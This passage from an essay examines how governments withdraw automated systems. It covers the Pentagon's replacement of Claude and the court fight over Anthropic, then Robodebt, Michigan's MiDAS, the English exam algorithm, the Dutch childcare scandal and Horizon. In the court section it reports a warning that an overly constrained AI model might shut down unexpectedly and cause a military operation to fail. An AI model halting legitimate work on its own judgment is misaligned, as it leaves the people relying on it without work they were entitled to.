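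Nobody has published a measure of how much work the switch disrupted. Saunders expected a loss of productivity. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Earlier that year, a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These statements concern different versions of the models, and the people making them had obvious preferences.

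Some harm would be hard to measure. Kahn worried that operators would at first look for the kinds of mistakes Claude had made, while its replacement made different ones.

AI continued to perform the function throughout. The Pentagon added suppliers, and its general-purpose platform GenAI.mil kept growing over the same months. Michael's remedy for relying on a single model was to use several, which does not preserve analysts who can work without AI.

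The closest case to a function withdrawal was small. An official told Reuters that some staff had gone back to querying large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. They evidently still knew how to do this about a year and a half after Claude was cleared. The official considered the change wasteful, but nobody reported how much slower the work became.

### Two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements and had given it too little notice or chance to respond. She also found that the procurement law behind the March designation was aimed at dangers such as sabotage and did not cover a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying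 Claude*, notes that her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another provider.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a designation of Anthropic under a second procurement law. The majority considered the designation reasonable after Anthropic had refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

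The judges disagreed sharply about the harm of keeping Claude, which is K in the revocation condition. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Lin had found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them once the Pentagon had the model.

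Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties supported the request, arguing that the ruling would threaten every defense contractor. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by then.

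Neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep Claude, and a rehearing is unlikely to change that. The litigation is about how far the government may go in punishing a supplier it no longer wants. Ending the mandate was legally simple, unlike ending Section 702 surveillance, where Congress had to let the statute lapse and the surveillance continued even after that.

### Systems that governments cancelled

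Governments have withdrawn automated systems, though nearly all of those systems were much simpler than Claude. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, documents 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled. Many were used to detect fraud, assess risks to children or guide the police.

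Governments most often cancelled a system because officials doubted that it worked, which was a factor in about half of the cases. Campaigners and journalists often added pressure, and around a third of the cases involved legal action. These reasons overlap, because a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation can make officials look harder at a system's results.

The study shows that governments can withdraw automated systems, but not how often they do. Redden and colleagues searched for cancellations, so their collection leaves out bad systems that governments kept. It probably also misses many systems that agencies dropped quietly.

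In a typical case, Illinois's child welfare department paid for software that estimated how likely a child was to be killed or seriously injured. The software gave more than 4,000 children a probability of at least 90%, while some children died without having received a high score. The department ended the program in 2017. Its investigators had never stopped visiting families and judging the danger themselves, so they could carry on without the scores.

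England withdrew an exam-grading algorithm even faster. The government had cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The model lowered almost 40% of A-level grades, which universities use to decide admissions. Students protested after receiving their results on August 13. On August 17, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

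The algorithm could be withdrawn in four days because the fallback was already complete. Every school had submitted its grades before the algorithm ran, so F, the cost of rebuilding the fallback, was close to zero. But even after four days, the withdrawal created a problem for universities, which had already used the lower grades to fill their places. About 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice university now qualified for it, and the government had to lift its limits on places in subjects such as medicine.

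### An agency that had already cut its staff

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency more closely resembled the hypothetical benefits office. In 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a computer system that could issue fraud findings against claimants and impose penalties without human review. The agency cut about a third of its staff around the same time. It stopped the fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and their lawyers challenged them.

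Employees later reviewed 22,427 of those findings and overturned 93% of them. They also checked about 31,000 cases in which a person had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. Human involvement evidently helped, but people working with a bad system still made many mistakes.

The agency took back this function despite its smaller workforce. Most of the fraud findings should never have been made, so there was far less real work to take back than the number of cases implied. Undone work adds to D, the disruption from withdrawal, only if it was worth doing. The 182,000 claims waiting at the benefits office add to D because they come from people who need money, but false fraud accusations that are no longer made do not, because people are better off without them.

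The agency also withdrew only the part that did the most harm. It kept MiDAS for the rest of its claims processing, which would have been much harder to hand back to human staff. Governments with a bad AI system may often be able to do the same, so the all-or-nothing choice in the benefits office example seems a little too stark.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt is the best-known automated system to be withdrawn from welfare administration. From 2016 the government used it to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two did not match, the person had to prove that the reported income was correct, often with payslips that were years old, or the government demanded repayment.

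Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights they spent on benefits. Averaging their earnings over the year's 26 fortnights makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 in each one, so the system wrongly calculates that they were overpaid.

Before Robodebt, Australian officials compared tax and benefit records but investigated any mismatch before claiming that someone owed money. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt raised this to as many as 20,000 a week by shifting most of the investigation to the people who received letters about a mismatch.

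The government had been warned about Robodebt. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging would not be a lawful basis for a debt unless parliament changed the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, decided several cases against the government, which neither appealed nor stopped the program. Ministers had counted on savings of more than A$1 billion, so ending the program meant finding that money elsewhere, and this budget problem had far more influence than the people receiving the letters.

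In September 2019 the government's own senior lawyer advised that raising debts from averaged income alone was unlawful. About two months later, on November 19, the department stopped doing it. Eight days after that, the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student who had received a Robodebt notice.

Parliament had never authorized Robodebt, so ending it did not require repealing a law. Returning to individual investigations at the old rate would have cut the number of cases by about 98%, but as in Michigan, much of the automated system's output had been worthless. Officials still knew how to verify income by requesting payslips. The government continued to use automation, and from December 2020 it took more income information directly from employers' payroll systems, which record what people earned and when.

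Keeping Robodebt was far more expensive than stopping it would have been. In May 2020 the Australian government promised to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. Robodebt was not irrevocable in the practical sense, because K exceeded the revocation cost almost from the start. It lasted three years because the officials and ministers who could have ended it ignored or denied the harm.

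### What remains after a system is gone

Withdrawing a system does not undo its earlier decisions. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority flagged possibly fraudulent applications for childcare benefits using an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families, often demanding tens of thousands of euros from them. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Frimpong notes that, according to government reports that year, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. Much of the damage came from harsh rules and the officials who applied them, so removing the algorithm could not have fully remedied it.

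Frimpong also describes how an abandoned system's output can survive in an agency's records, where staff treat it as fact. The benefits office would still have five years of urgency scores in its files, and the housing department might go on treating a household that once scored above 80 as a priority. Caseworkers who learned the job with the system might keep looking for the signs of urgency it used.

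As a remedy, he proposes a formal shutdown procedure in which the agency preserves a record of the affected decisions, reviews what went wrong, lets people contest the results and makes someone responsible for repairs. This would add to the burden of withdrawal, but most of that burden comes from harm the system has already done. The agency would owe the same repairs if it kept the system.

There is little evidence about how organizations work after they remove an algorithm. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down women. Journalists documented the tool's bias in some detail, but Frimpong found no independent account of whether the tool had changed how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants afterwards.

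### Horizon

The British Post Office kept a faulty system, Fujitsu's Horizon, for much longer. It introduced Horizon from 1999 to record sales and cash in post office branches. When the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually required the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, to cover it. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

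Fujitsu's engineers knew about some of Horizon's faults from the early years. Independent investigators hired by the Post Office reported defects in 2013, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024. Yet branches were still using Horizon at the end of 2025, six years after the judgment, and the Post Office had again extended Fujitsu's contract while it worked on a replacement.

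Two things kept Horizon in place. For most of the system's first 20 years, the Post Office insisted that it was reliable. Admitting otherwise would have undermined its prosecutions and exposed it to compensation claims. The harm of keeping Horizon fell almost entirely on subpostmasters, who had little say. In those years the Post Office had no honest estimate of K.

After 2019 the Post Office could no longer deny the faults in Horizon, but it had nothing to replace it with. Around 11,500 branches used the system to sell stamps, take bill payments and handle banking for customers of other companies, and going back to paper accounts was not realistic. An attempt to move to an IBM system had already failed in the 2010s. The Post Office then tried to build its own replacement, but the estimated cost rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and it began looking for a system to buy.

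Keeping Horizon this long can be partly defended. The High Court judge found the version then in use far more reliable than the earlier ones, and the Post Office had stopped prosecuting subpostmasters based on its figures. Both changes reduced K. But in a 2024 survey for the public inquiry, most of the subpostmasters who replied said they had seen unexplained discrepancies since 2020.

Replacing Horizon with other accounting software would be comparable to switching AI providers, and the Post Office has tried to do it for many years without success. The Pentagon replaced Claude in seven months. Its switch was probably easier mainly because Claude's rivals could already do most of the same work, while no other company sold a system that fitted the Post Office's products, equipment and connections to banks. A government that builds hundreds of special workflows around an AI model could end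 up in a position closer to the Post Office's, even if the model itself is easy to change.

### How well the older cases fit AI

These cases probably make function withdrawal look easier than it would be with a well-established AI mandate. Most of the cancelled systems had existed for only a few years, and many of them produced a score or a warning for someone who still did the rest of the job. An AI system that reads the evidence and drafts the decision takes over more of that person's work. The agency would then have fewer experienced staff to fall back on, particularly if it stopped hiring.

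People could also prove that the older systems were wrong. Anyone with a year of payslips could show that Robodebt's averaging had produced a false debt, and the problem was the same in every case. An AI model might treat similar claims differently for reasons that neither the caseworker nor the claimant could reconstruct. Courts and journalists would then need to examine many decisions to establish a pattern, and the agency could lose more staff before anyone had a good case for withdrawal.

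Agencies often ignored clear evidence of faults in simple systems, so better evidence would not have been enough. Robodebt continued for years after the first legal warning, and the Post Office defended Horizon, its accounting program, for much longer. Today's AI systems receive far more public attention than Horizon did in 1999, which may make their faults harder to hide.

No government appears to have taken back a major function from a modern AI system after losing most of the people who used to do the work. South Africa could be a useful test with older automation if the ruling against its automated grant vetting survives the government's appeal.
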